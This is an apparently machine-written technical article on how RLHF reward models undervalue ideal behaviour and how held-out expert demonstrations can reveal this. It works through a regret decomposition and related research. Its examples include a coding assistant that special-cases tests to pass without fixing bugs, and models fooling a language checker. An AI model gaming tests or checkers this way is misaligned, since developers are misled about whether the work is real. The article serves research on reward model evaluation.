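# Using expert demonstrations to test whether a reward model undervalues what an ideal policy would do

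## Two kinds of reward error and where each one hides

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the score, so developers of language models often train a second model, the reward model, to estimate it. The reward model usually learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

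A reward model is an estimate and will be wrong in places. If it scores bad behaviour too high, training produces a lot of that behaviour and people eventually notice. Scoring good behaviour too low is harder to detect, because training moves the system away from the behaviour that would reveal the error, so the error can last indefinitely. People can look for such errors using demonstrations, which are recordings of a skilled person or a stronger system doing the task, because the reward model can score a demonstration even if the trained system would never have produced it.

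### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step a system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an *expert*, human or machine, who may be good at the task but not perfect.

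The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted less. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of about a third.

Two policies can differ in complicated ways, but for computing returns one summary of each is enough. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

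d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

Take a policy that reads a bug report at step 0 and edits code at every later step. With γ = 0.9, reading has a share of 0.1 and editing a share of 0.9. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same quantity without the factor (1 − γ), and note that a policy's expected return is its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward, pair by pair, and summed. On a per-step scale:

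expected return = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a)

The return is a weighted average of the reward, and the weights depend on which states the policy visits and which actions it takes. A language model is a policy over texts. When the reward model scores only complete answers, each trajectory has one step. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the occupancy measure is the probability of each answer.

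The *true reward* would express exactly what the developers want, but nobody observes it. Training maximises the *learned reward*, which is the reward model's estimate of the true reward. An *ideal policy* maximises the true reward. *Regret* is how much lower the trained policy's true return is than the ideal policy's.

### The regret identity

Write T for a policy's return under the true reward and L for its return under the learned reward. Regret is T(ideal) − T(trained). Adding and subtracting L(ideal) and L(trained) changes nothing and splits the regret into three parts:

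regret = (T(ideal) − L(ideal)) + (L(ideal) − L(trained)) + (L(trained) − T(trained))

The first bracketed term is *undervaluation*, the amount by which the learned reward scores the ideal policy's behaviour too low. The last is *overvaluation*, the amount by which it scores the trained policy's behaviour too high. The middle term is the optimisation gap. If training has fully maximised the learned reward, no policy scores higher than the trained one, so this gap is zero or negative and all the regret must come from the two valuation errors.

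Undervaluation is the true reward minus the learned reward, averaged over the ideal policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy visits each state and action. Overvaluation is the learned reward minus the true reward, averaged over the trained policy's occupancy measure. Both average the same error function, with opposite signs, over the states and actions that different policies visit.

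Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version of this identity for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try things out. Their version concerns errors in estimated long-run values rather than in rewards, but it has the same structure. They call the trained-policy part "spurious correlation" and the ideal-policy part "intrinsic uncertainty", and they regard the trained-policy part as harder to control. They illustrate why with a one-step example, in which a learner estimates each action's reward by averaging the trials it has and then takes the action with the highest average. An action with a single lucky trial can easily have the highest average. Each action's estimate is unbiased, but the estimate for the chosen action is too high on average because the learner chose it for being high. The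 ideal action does not depend on the data, so errors in its estimate cancel out on average.

That last point is reassuring only if the errors are unbiased. Averaging does not correct a reward model that systematically underrates some kind of excellent work, and this is the case that matters when using demonstrations.

The identity also implies that if the learned reward were within ε of the true reward everywhere, undervaluation and overvaluation could contribute at most ε each, so a fully optimised policy would have regret of at most 2ε. John Wentworth makes this argument in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduces the paper of the same name. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Wentworth concludes that its bad cases come from failures of generalisation, where the proxy works in one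 regime but fails in another. One of the paper's authors largely conceded this, replying that two reward functions often seem close only because people compare them on the states and actions that one particular policy produces.

### Three ways to fix a bug

Suppose a coding assistant gets a failing program and can respond in three ways. It can patch the faulty function, redesign the component so that the whole class of bug disappears, or special-case the tests by adding code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without fixing anything.

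| Fix | True reward | Learned reward | Learned minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Redesign | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Special-case the tests | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Training on the learned reward produces the patch, which has the highest learned score, but the ideal policy is the redesign. Undervaluation is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, the optimisation gap is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and overvaluation is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The regret is their sum, 0.7 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.4.

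The reward model is exactly right about everything the trained assistant does. All of the regret comes from its error on a fix that the assistant no longer proposes. It is also badly wrong about special-casing the tests, but that error adds no regret here because special-casing still scores 0.1 below the patch.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a good counterpart example. A system can give three answers whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the two better answers 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that is especially strong in the worst answer, so the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Training therefore ends at the worst answer. With acceptability as the true reward, the identity gives 0.28 − 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.50. Here the trained system's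 output is plainly bad, and anyone who reads a few answers will see that they do not deserve the highest score.

### What the trained system's own output can reveal

The natural way to audit a reward model is to sample behaviour from the trained policy, have careful judges assess it, and compare their assessments with the learned scores. The average difference estimates how much the reward model overvalues that behaviour, and more samples make the estimate more precise.

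Such samples cannot be used to estimate undervaluation, however many there are. Suppose the redesign is worth 1.0 in one world, as above, but is a bad idea worth 0.2 in another. In both worlds, the assistant produces patches, the judges give them 0.6, and the learned scores are the same. Regret is 0.4 in the first world and zero in the second, but the data are identical, so no analysis of the data can tell the two worlds apart.

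A trained policy seldom drops an alternative completely, so an auditor could in principle still find the occasional redesign, but the reward error makes redesigns rarer, and stronger optimisation makes them rarer still. Suppose the assistant began with 49% patches, 49% special-casing and 2% redesigns. RLHF commonly includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best achievable policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this known result. At β = 0.1, the redesign appears about once in 670 answers. At β = 0.05, which allows stronger optimisation, it appears about once in 11,000.

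An experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows the effect in real training. The researchers trained language models on problems with an automatic checker, which they rigged to reject every answer in English, so that only correct answers in another language could earn a reward. At the start, the checker rejected nearly all correct answers. That rate then fell quickly, though nobody had repaired the checker, because the models' answers had changed. Qwen had switched to Chinese, and OLMo had begun inserting repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Someone who tested the checker on the models' own answers late in training would have found few wrongful rejections.

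The damage in that experiment was mild. Training was slower, but the models still improved because the checker accepted correct answers in Chinese, which are about as good as correct answers in English. According to the same paper, if a checker rejects everything from some domain, training on that domain gets no useful signal and can at best plateau. The harm from undervaluation therefore depends on whether an equally good alternative still earns reward, and in the bug example there is no such alternative.

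Overvaluation is easier to notice. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard picture of reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as measured by human judgement or separate evaluations, stops improving and then declines. Researchers often look for this decline. Karwowski and colleagues tested deliberately imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, collecting 30,400 data points, and found that true return dropped in 19.3% of the experiments as optimisation pressure rose.

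Their measure compares the end of training with the best point along the way. This is sensible for studying over-optimisation, but it misses undervaluation. In the bug example with the 49/49/2 starting mix, the assistant's average true reward starts at 0.31 and rises steadily towards 0.6 as optimisation pressure increases. Because the reward never drops, the measure shows no error, even though the regret is 0.4.

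The most widely used formal definition of reward hacking does cover the example, in a slightly surprising way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a learned reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. Moving from redesign to patch raises the learned return from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the true return from 1.0 to 0.6, so the learned reward is hackable. But the definition compares all pairs of policies, including pairs that no training run passes between. An assistant that never favoured redesigns in the first place will not make that move while anyone is watching. (The condition is also very strict. Over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so nearly every learned reward fails it.)

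### Only differences in score matter

Adding 0.7 to every learned score in the bug example raises the patch to 1.3, the redesign to 1.0 and special-casing to 1.2. Training still ends at the patch, the regret is still 0.4 and the optimisation gap is still −0.3. But undervaluation is now 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and overvaluation is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. The whole error has moved from the redesign's score to the patch's score.

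This works for any constant c. Every occupancy measure sums to 1, so adding c to the learned reward lowers undervaluation by c and raises overvaluation by c. Their sum stays put, because it equals the true gap between the two policies minus the learned gap: (1.0 − 0.6) − (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.7. (The argument does need every policy to be on the clock for equally long. If some policies end an episode early and stop collecting reward, a constant bonus per step favours the ones that dawdle.)

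Undervaluation is therefore always relative. Saying that a reward model scores the redesign too low is meaningful only with the addition "compared with the patch". This matters for reward models that learn from comparisons, which commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, so comparing answers to one prompt doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for that prompt.

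The audit in the previous section therefore needs an anchor, a reference answer whose score counts as correct. Choosing the anchor sets the constant. With special-casing as the anchor, every learned score falls by 0.5, and the same reward model now undervalues the redesign by 1.2 and the patch by 0.5. The sum is still 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. The comparison between the ideal policy's behaviour and the trained policy's behaviour is the same under every anchor, but nobody can make it from the trained policy's samples alone.

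*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, describes a checker by the share of incorrect answers it accepts (false positives) and the share of correct answers it rejects (false negatives). These are the pass-or-fail versions of overvaluation and undervaluation. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.4, correct answers earn 0.6 on average and incorrect ones earn 0.1. Many training methods subtract the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant 0.1 and leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. If all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected, the errors weaken the signal but don't change how answers rank on average. A much lower rejection rate could do far more harm than a random 40% if all the rejected correct answers were redesigns.

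### Where undervaluation comes from

Real errors tend to cluster. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were in fact correct. (This is not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected.) The main cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or in the answer key, which string matching handles badly, so the checker tended to reject one particular kind of correct answer. Researchers could find this error because the model had already produced the answers, which could then be re-marked.

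Learned reward models can also score good behaviour too low because they have few examples of it to train on. Zhang and colleagues note that excellent answers are by definition rare under the model that developers want to improve, so sampling from that model yields few of them. They also argue that a shortage of data does the most harm among these answers. Their theorem assumes that the learned reward only reshuffles the true scores and that the true scores of the starting model's answers are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Training then gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its learned score. With β = 0.1, an answer at the top of the scale has about 150 times the weight of one in the middle. In their calculations, training with a reward model that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly and misgrades all the rest still comes close to the optimal win rate at moderate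 distances from the starting model. The theorem depends on its assumptions, but the lesson that a reward model most needs to be accurate on the best answers probably holds more generally.

Raters can also fail to notice quality. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this error as the amount by which a trajectory's true return exceeds the return that a person infers from the visible part of it. Even with correct labels, a reward model can misgeneralise, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists as a fundamental problem. The model can rely on incidental features of its training examples and then score unfamiliar behaviour badly. Such behaviour might be a redesign that touches twelve files, which looks little like the small, tidy patches that fill most datasets.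 Some methods undervalue on purpose by subtracting a penalty wherever data are thin. Jin and colleagues prove that this pessimism removes the trained policy's part of the regret and leaves a bound that depends on uncertainty along the ideal policy's path.

### When a low score does harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives serious grounds to think that undervaluation usually does not matter. It analyses policy gradient, the family of methods that most RLHF uses, which raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lowers the rest. It finds that many reward errors do not slow the growth of true reward. An answer whose learned score is below the starting average will generally gain no probability, so getting its exact score wrong is harmless. Some undervaluation even helps. In one simulation, the best answer is worth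 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer is more likely than the best one at the start, the policy concentrates on it and stalls. If the mediocre answer is scored at −1 instead, the policy goes straight to the best one.

The result that undervaluing an answer is harmless does not hold for the answer with the highest true reward. An ideal policy would give that answer, so undervaluing ideal behaviour can still do damage. Most scores that are too low are harmless, but the harmful ones are concentrated where the reward model has the least training data.

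Their second result is that errors on answers that are very unlikely at the start of training have almost no effect on it, even with exact gradients, because policy gradient scales each answer's influence by its current probability. A correct score for ideal behaviour is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. If the assistant proposes a redesign once in a billion attempts, training would still end at the patch even after the redesign's score was corrected from 0.3 to 1.0. The identity would then read 0 + 0.4 + 0, with the same regret as before but all of it in the optimisation gap.

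I would not lean too hard on the second result for long training runs, though.

The guarantee holds only if the starting probability is exponentially small in the length of training, and the proof covers a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. Ordinary training can easily change how often the assistant proposes a fix that it starts out proposing once in fifty attempts, and the learned score determines whether that fix becomes more common or disappears.

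### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preferences, which is the share of answer pairs not used in training where the better answer gets the higher score. A model with high accuracy can still make large errors of either kind.

The two small examples show why it does not. On pairs of different answers drawn from the coding assistant's starting mix, the reward model ranks the patch against special-casing correctly but gets both comparisons with the redesign wrong, so it ranks the best answer last. Since redesigns make up 2% of the answers, its accuracy is about 92%. In the example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the rare answer is the worst one, and the reward model ranks it first. The proportions are the same and the reward model again gets only the comparisons with the rare answer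 wrong, so its accuracy is also about 92%.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that a reward model that predicts well on the distribution that supplied its training pairs is not guaranteed to behave well on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. The regret identity adds a third distribution to consider, that of the ideal policy, which may differ from both.

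*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. The researchers trained ten reward models on preference data with different fractions of the labels flipped. Each served in turn as the "golden" reward, standing in for the true one, while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers then optimised a policy against each reward model and compared its gain in golden reward with the gain from optimising the golden reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling, where the system writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and 0.61 under PPO, a common policy gradient method. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

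How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which answers the test pairs contained. For PPO, it predicted them best when the better answer in each pair came from near the top of the golden ranking and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-n, pairs from lower in the ranking worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder and so reaches the high-scoring region, where agreement between the two rewards matters more.

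Their measure of regret is narrower than the one in the identity. It compares against the policy that the same algorithm reaches from the same starting point with the golden reward, so it misses excellent behaviour that neither run discovers. The errors also came from random label flips, which do less harm than a consistent blind spot. The correlations are therefore more likely to overstate the usefulness of accuracy than to understate it.

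Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy poorly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this by reward variance, the spread of scores over the answers the current policy is likely to give. When the variance is low, the gradient is close to zero, and they prove that the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A reward model that scored the redesign 0.51, the patch 0.50 and special-casing 0.49 would have perfect accuracy but would train the policy very slowly. It would also undervalue the redesign in the relative sense, because its learned lead over the patch is 0.01 and the true lead is 0.4.

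Razin and colleagues tested this by training a language model of 2.8 billion parameters with reward models of differing accuracy and variance. One was a flattened copy of the reward used as the ground truth, with smaller differences between scores but every ranking intact. Its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary reward models, whose accuracy on the policy's own answers was only 59% to 66%. True reward rose markedly more slowly with the flattened copy than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from so few reward models, one of them flat by design, that the exact coefficients should not carry much weight. The advantage of the inaccurate reward models was also temporary. With longer training, true reward levelled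 off sooner with them and could fall. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every starting policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. In most categories of this benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. This is a strong result for accuracy, but choosing among 16 ready-made answers tests the reward model only on behaviour that the language model already produces.

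The results were different when Malik and colleagues actually trained policies, running PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly identified the weakest reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models with a different lineage from the policy, meaning that developers had built them from a different parent model. Some of these scored near the top of the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy at all. Training also went worse when the prompts used in PPO didn't match those in the reward model's training data. Neither this experiment nor a benchmark score shows whether those reward models overvalued what the policy did or undervalued what it should have done.

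Shang and colleagues tried to improve on plain accuracy with a metric that ignores a wrong ranking when every inferior answer in the comparison scores below the policy's average. They reasoned that such answers will not gain probability anyway. Across four language models and 13 reward models, the new metric usually predicted true improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

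The repair also makes undervaluation a little harder to detect. In the bug example, the starting policy's average learned score is 0.545. Special-casing scores 0.5, below that average, so the metric ignores the reward model's error in ranking it above the redesign. The metric still counts the error of ranking the patch above the redesign, but only if the test set contains such a pair, which requires someone to have written a redesign.

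## Scoring demonstrations with the learned reward

Demonstrations can supply the redesigns that such a test set needs, and the simplest way to use them is to score them. The test goes like this:

1. Set aside demonstrations that played no part in training the reward model or the policy.
2. Score them with the learned reward and take the average.
3. Train a policy to maximise the same learned reward, with as little restraint as practical.
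4. Run the policy from the same starting points, which for a language model means the same prompts, and score its outputs in the same way.
5. Subtract the experts' average from the policy's average, then read the cases where the two differ most.

In the bug example, the expert's redesign scores 0.3 and the trained assistant's patch scores 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. Someone can then compare the two fixes and ask why the reward model scored the patch higher.

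A reward model trained on the demonstrations may score them highly and still score other expert work badly. The demonstrations and the policy's outputs have to start from the same prompts because a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero. Subtracting one score from the other within each prompt removes any difference in level between prompts. A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model also keeps its score down, which hides part of the gap between the policy's score and the demonstrations' score.

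### Non-compatibility

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, turn it into a checking problem: given a candidate reward and an expert's demonstrations, how badly do they fit? Their measure is *non-compatibility*:

non-compatibility = best return achievable under the reward − expert's return under the same reward

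The gap between the best achievable score and the expert's score is zero when no policy scores higher than the expert. Earlier theory distinguished only between rewards that make the expert exactly optimal (the "feasible reward set") and all others. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate what this distinction misses with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and always eats the muffin.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
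|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Cake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-compatibility | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

None of these rewards makes the muffin the best choice, so they all fail the yes-or-no criterion, even though A comes close and B is far off. C has the same non-compatibility as A even though it ranks soup highest, because watching someone eat muffins gives no information about how they would rank cake and soup.

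Apart from sampling error, the gap measured in the test is a lower bound on non-compatibility. Non-compatibility depends on the best achievable return, and training may find a policy whose return is lower.

The gap can also be negative, which means the demonstrations score higher than anything found during training. If developers corrected the redesign's score to 1.0 but the assistant still learned to produce patches, the gap would be 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. This suggests that exploration or optimisation failed, so lowering the patch's score would be the wrong first repair.

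### Estimating the two returns

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL (compatibility for inverse reinforcement learning), estimates the expert's return and the best achievable return from separate data. It estimates the expert's return by adding up the learned reward along each demonstration and averaging the totals. To estimate the best achievable return, it explores the environment to learn where each action leads, then computes the best plan for the learned reward. One round of exploration can serve many candidate rewards. The algorithm then subtracts the expert's estimated return from the best achievable one and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold.

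The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad reward or to reject a good one. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the estimate is accurate to within 0.02. A threshold of 0.12 accepts every reward whose true non-compatibility is at most 0.1, but may also accept some with values up to 0.14. A threshold of 0.08 accepts nothing above 0.1, but may reject some rewards with values as low as 0.06. Someone looking for undervaluation would normally prefer the stricter threshold, because a false alarm only means spending an afternoon reading demonstrations.

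The test should not require the expert's suboptimality under the learned reward to be exactly zero, and noise is not the only reason. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which introduced CATY-IRL, considers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It proves that if no such weighting separates the expert's actions from the alternatives, the expert is exactly optimal only under the reward that is zero everywhere. A test with zero tolerance would then accept only that reward, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal.

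The exploration step is necessary because demonstrations alone do not determine the best achievable return. In the 2025 paper's proof, an expert always takes the first of two actions, which leads to a state worth 0. The second action might lead to the same state or to one worth 1. Non-compatibility is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and even infinitely many demonstrations would not distinguish them. For a fixed dataset without exploration, Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest non-compatibility consistent with the data.

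This difficulty does not arise for a language model that writes a single answer, because the reward model can score any text. It does arise for a coding agent that acts on a live system, where nobody knows what an untried command would have done. Single answers are difficult for a different reason: there are far too many possible ones to search. CATY-IRL's guarantees cover small environments, or large ones with a simple linear structure, and the 2024 paper leaves experiments out of its scope. With language models, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is used in place of the best plan, and nobody can certify how close it comes.

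### How many demonstrations

The expert's side of the gap is an ordinary average, so a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sample size. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and n demonstrations are independent, the probability that their average misses the expert's true average by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 that is about 738 demonstrations. Halving the error takes four times as many. Showing that a gap as large as 0.3 is real takes far fewer, since 82 demonstrations put the average within 0.15. The policy's average also has sampling error, but more outputs from the policy are easy to generate.

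Many reward models give scores that aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores span ten points, 738 demonstrations give an error of 0.5, which is the same fraction of the range as an error of 0.05 on scores from 0 to 1.

The formula assumes that the reward was fixed before anyone looked at the demonstrations. Checking 100 fixed reward models at once takes about 1,659 demonstrations, since the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But training on the demonstrations could have produced almost any reward, depending on what they contained. In Lazzati and colleagues' bound, the number of demonstrations needed to cover all possible rewards at once grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, which is impractically large for language. Holding demonstrations out of training avoids this requirement because the reward model is then fixed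 before it is tested on them.

A precise average can also miss a problem that affects only a few prompts. If the reward model underrates expert work by 0.3 on 5% of prompts and is right on the rest, the average shifts by 0.015, well inside an error of 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.015 would take about 8,200 demonstrations. Sorting the demonstrations by type beforehand, for instance into redesigns and small repairs, is a much more efficient way to find such a problem.

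### What a gap proves

Suppose that the expert is ideal. The regret identity then turns the gap into a statement about errors. Its optimisation gap is the measured gap with the sign reversed, so moving it to the other side gives

undervaluation + overvaluation = regret + gap

For a fully optimised policy, the gap equals the non-compatibility. In the bug example, the two sides are 0.7 + 0 and 0.4 + 0.3, which both equal 0.7.

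Regret cannot be negative, so the two valuation errors must add up to at least the gap, and at least one must be half the gap or more. A correct reward could not produce a positive gap, because no policy can score higher than an ideal expert under the true reward.

The gap doesn't show which of the two errors is responsible. Suppose the patch is really worth 0, because it hides the fault and lets it corrupt data later, and the redesign is worth exactly its learned score of 0.3. The learned scores and the gap are unchanged, but undervaluation is now 0 and overvaluation is 0.6. Regret is 0.3, so the sum still works. Developers should lower the score for patches in this case, whereas in the original example they should raise the score for redesigns.

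Judging the trained policy's own output can sometimes settle the matter. Because regret is at least zero,

undervaluation ≥ gap − overvaluation

If careful judges give the patches 0.6, matching the learned score, then the reward model doesn't overvalue the patches and must undervalue the expert's work by at least 0.3. The judges don't have to assess a redesign, which helps when the experts know more than the judges do. The bound is loose here, since the true undervaluation is 0.7, and it requires the judges to use the same scale as the reward model. It is also uninformative in the second case, where overvaluation exceeds the gap.

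When human judges are scarce, a second reward model can give a rough estimate of overvaluation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the usual method, in which the optimised reward model and a held-out one score the same outputs. The difference between their scores shows how far the policy has exploited quirks of the optimised model. This comparison complements the demonstration test, which uses one reward model to score two sets of outputs. The comparison can mislead if both of its reward models learned the same bias.

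A quick read is sometimes enough to show that a reward model has ranked two texts wrongly. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters against a reward model that gives each text a single score. Some of the Qwen model's responses soon turned into gibberish, and a separate evaluation model scored them low. If a reward model scores text like that above a good writer's, it clearly overvalues the gibberish. Errors are harder to spot when both texts look competent.

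### When a small gap means little

A reward model that gives every answer the same score passes the test perfectly, because every policy, including the expert's, achieves the best return and the gap is zero. But a policy can't learn anything from such a reward. If the coding assistant stays at its starting mix, its regret is about 0.69.

Less extreme flattening has a similar effect. Halving every score in the bug example halves the gap, from 0.3 to 0.15, though training to the maximum would still end at the patch. Adding a constant to every score leaves the gap unchanged. Lazzati and colleagues also consider dividing the expert's return by the best return. This ratio doesn't depend on scale, but it changes when a constant is added. Adding 0.7 to each score in the example raises it from 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 to 1.0/1.3 = 0.77. For reward models trained on comparisons, this is a worse defect than dependence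 on scale, because their zero point is arbitrary.

A practical remedy is to divide the gap by the standard deviation of the scores of the starting policy's answers. In the bug example that standard deviation is about 0.06, so the gap is about five standard deviations, and adding a constant to the reward or rescaling it doesn't change this result. If the reward is constant, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined, which is appropriate because a constant reward can't distinguish between answers.

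Even a reward with plenty of variation can have a small gap and be dangerous to optimise. In the 2024 paper's version of the food example, the true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. One candidate reward assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup. Training on it produces a policy that chooses cake, with a regret of 0.01. Another assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Training on it produces a policy that chooses soup, with a regret of 2. Both candidates have a non-compatibility of 0.01. The second policy's regret comes almost entirely from overvaluing soup, which does not appear in the demonstrations.

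Lazzati and colleagues prove that more demonstrations cannot fix this. Even with complete knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy, no algorithm can guarantee a reward that agrees with the true one about all policies. They do give a sufficient condition for safe use, which the soup-eater fails: every policy that scores close to the best under the learned reward must visit nearly the same states and take nearly the same actions as the expert. Such a policy's true return is then close to the expert's.

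Some training methods shrink the gap by design. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes training a policy to score highly while training the reward model to give that policy low scores. This directly pushes down the policy's side of the comparison, so a small gap afterwards is weaker evidence than usual. The paper also warns that too much pessimism makes the reward model underestimate high-quality policies, which training then excludes. Held-out demonstrations are a good check for this. If their scores fall along with those of the exploits, the pessimism has gone too far.

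### Style and substance

Human demonstrations differ from a trained policy's outputs in many ways besides quality, and the reward model may respond to any of them. *ExpertGenQA* (2025), a study of question writing in specialised fields, found that rephrasing machine-written questions to sound more human sharply raised their scores from a large reward model. Such a model could score expert demonstrations well because they sound human, even if it missed what was good about them, and the gap would look reassuringly small.

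One control is to rewrite the demonstrations in the policy's style, keeping the substance, and score them again. If the scores change a lot, the original score gap was partly due to wording.

Another approach is to score a demonstration step by step. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) tested a reward model for writing quality by applying experts' edits to a draft a few at a time, and found that the score rose gradually as the edits accumulated. Experts also ranked sets of three texts: a machine-written draft, a randomly chosen machine edit of it, and the edit that the reward model scored highest among 20 candidates. The larger the gap in score between two texts, the more often experts preferred the higher-scoring one. Where the score fails to rise, the same procedure would locate an error much more precisely than a single total does, because it identifies the edit that an expert thought worth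 making but that did not raise the score.

### An early experiment with language models

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, published the numbers that the test needs, although they were after something else. They wanted to stop policies from exploiting reward models, and proposed to train a policy to match the demonstration's score instead of getting the highest score it can. They call this Reward Calibration from Demonstration. For an answer y to a prompt with demonstration D, the policy receives

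−(learned score of y − learned score of D)²

The most useful experiment used Reddit posts and summaries of them. The policy was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. A 70-billion-parameter chat model judged the results.

| Summaries | Mean learned score | Mean length in tokens | AI-judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 |
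| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 |
| RL without a penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 |
| Score matching | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 |
| RL with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.99 |
| Score and length matching | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations word by word. The fine-tuned policy matched their length but scored 0.03, lower than the 0.45 the model scored before training. Its outputs are therefore a poor substitute for the expert demonstrations in this test. Using its score to estimate theirs would have given a gap of 5.61 instead of 1.50.

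The gap of 1.50 between unpenalised RL and the demonstrations is hard to interpret. If the demonstrations were ideal, the gap would prove that the reward model was wrong about something, but each was only the summary that annotators confidently preferred out of two machine-written ones. The AI judge rated the RL summaries higher for success, factuality and naturalness, so some or all of the gap could be real improvement.

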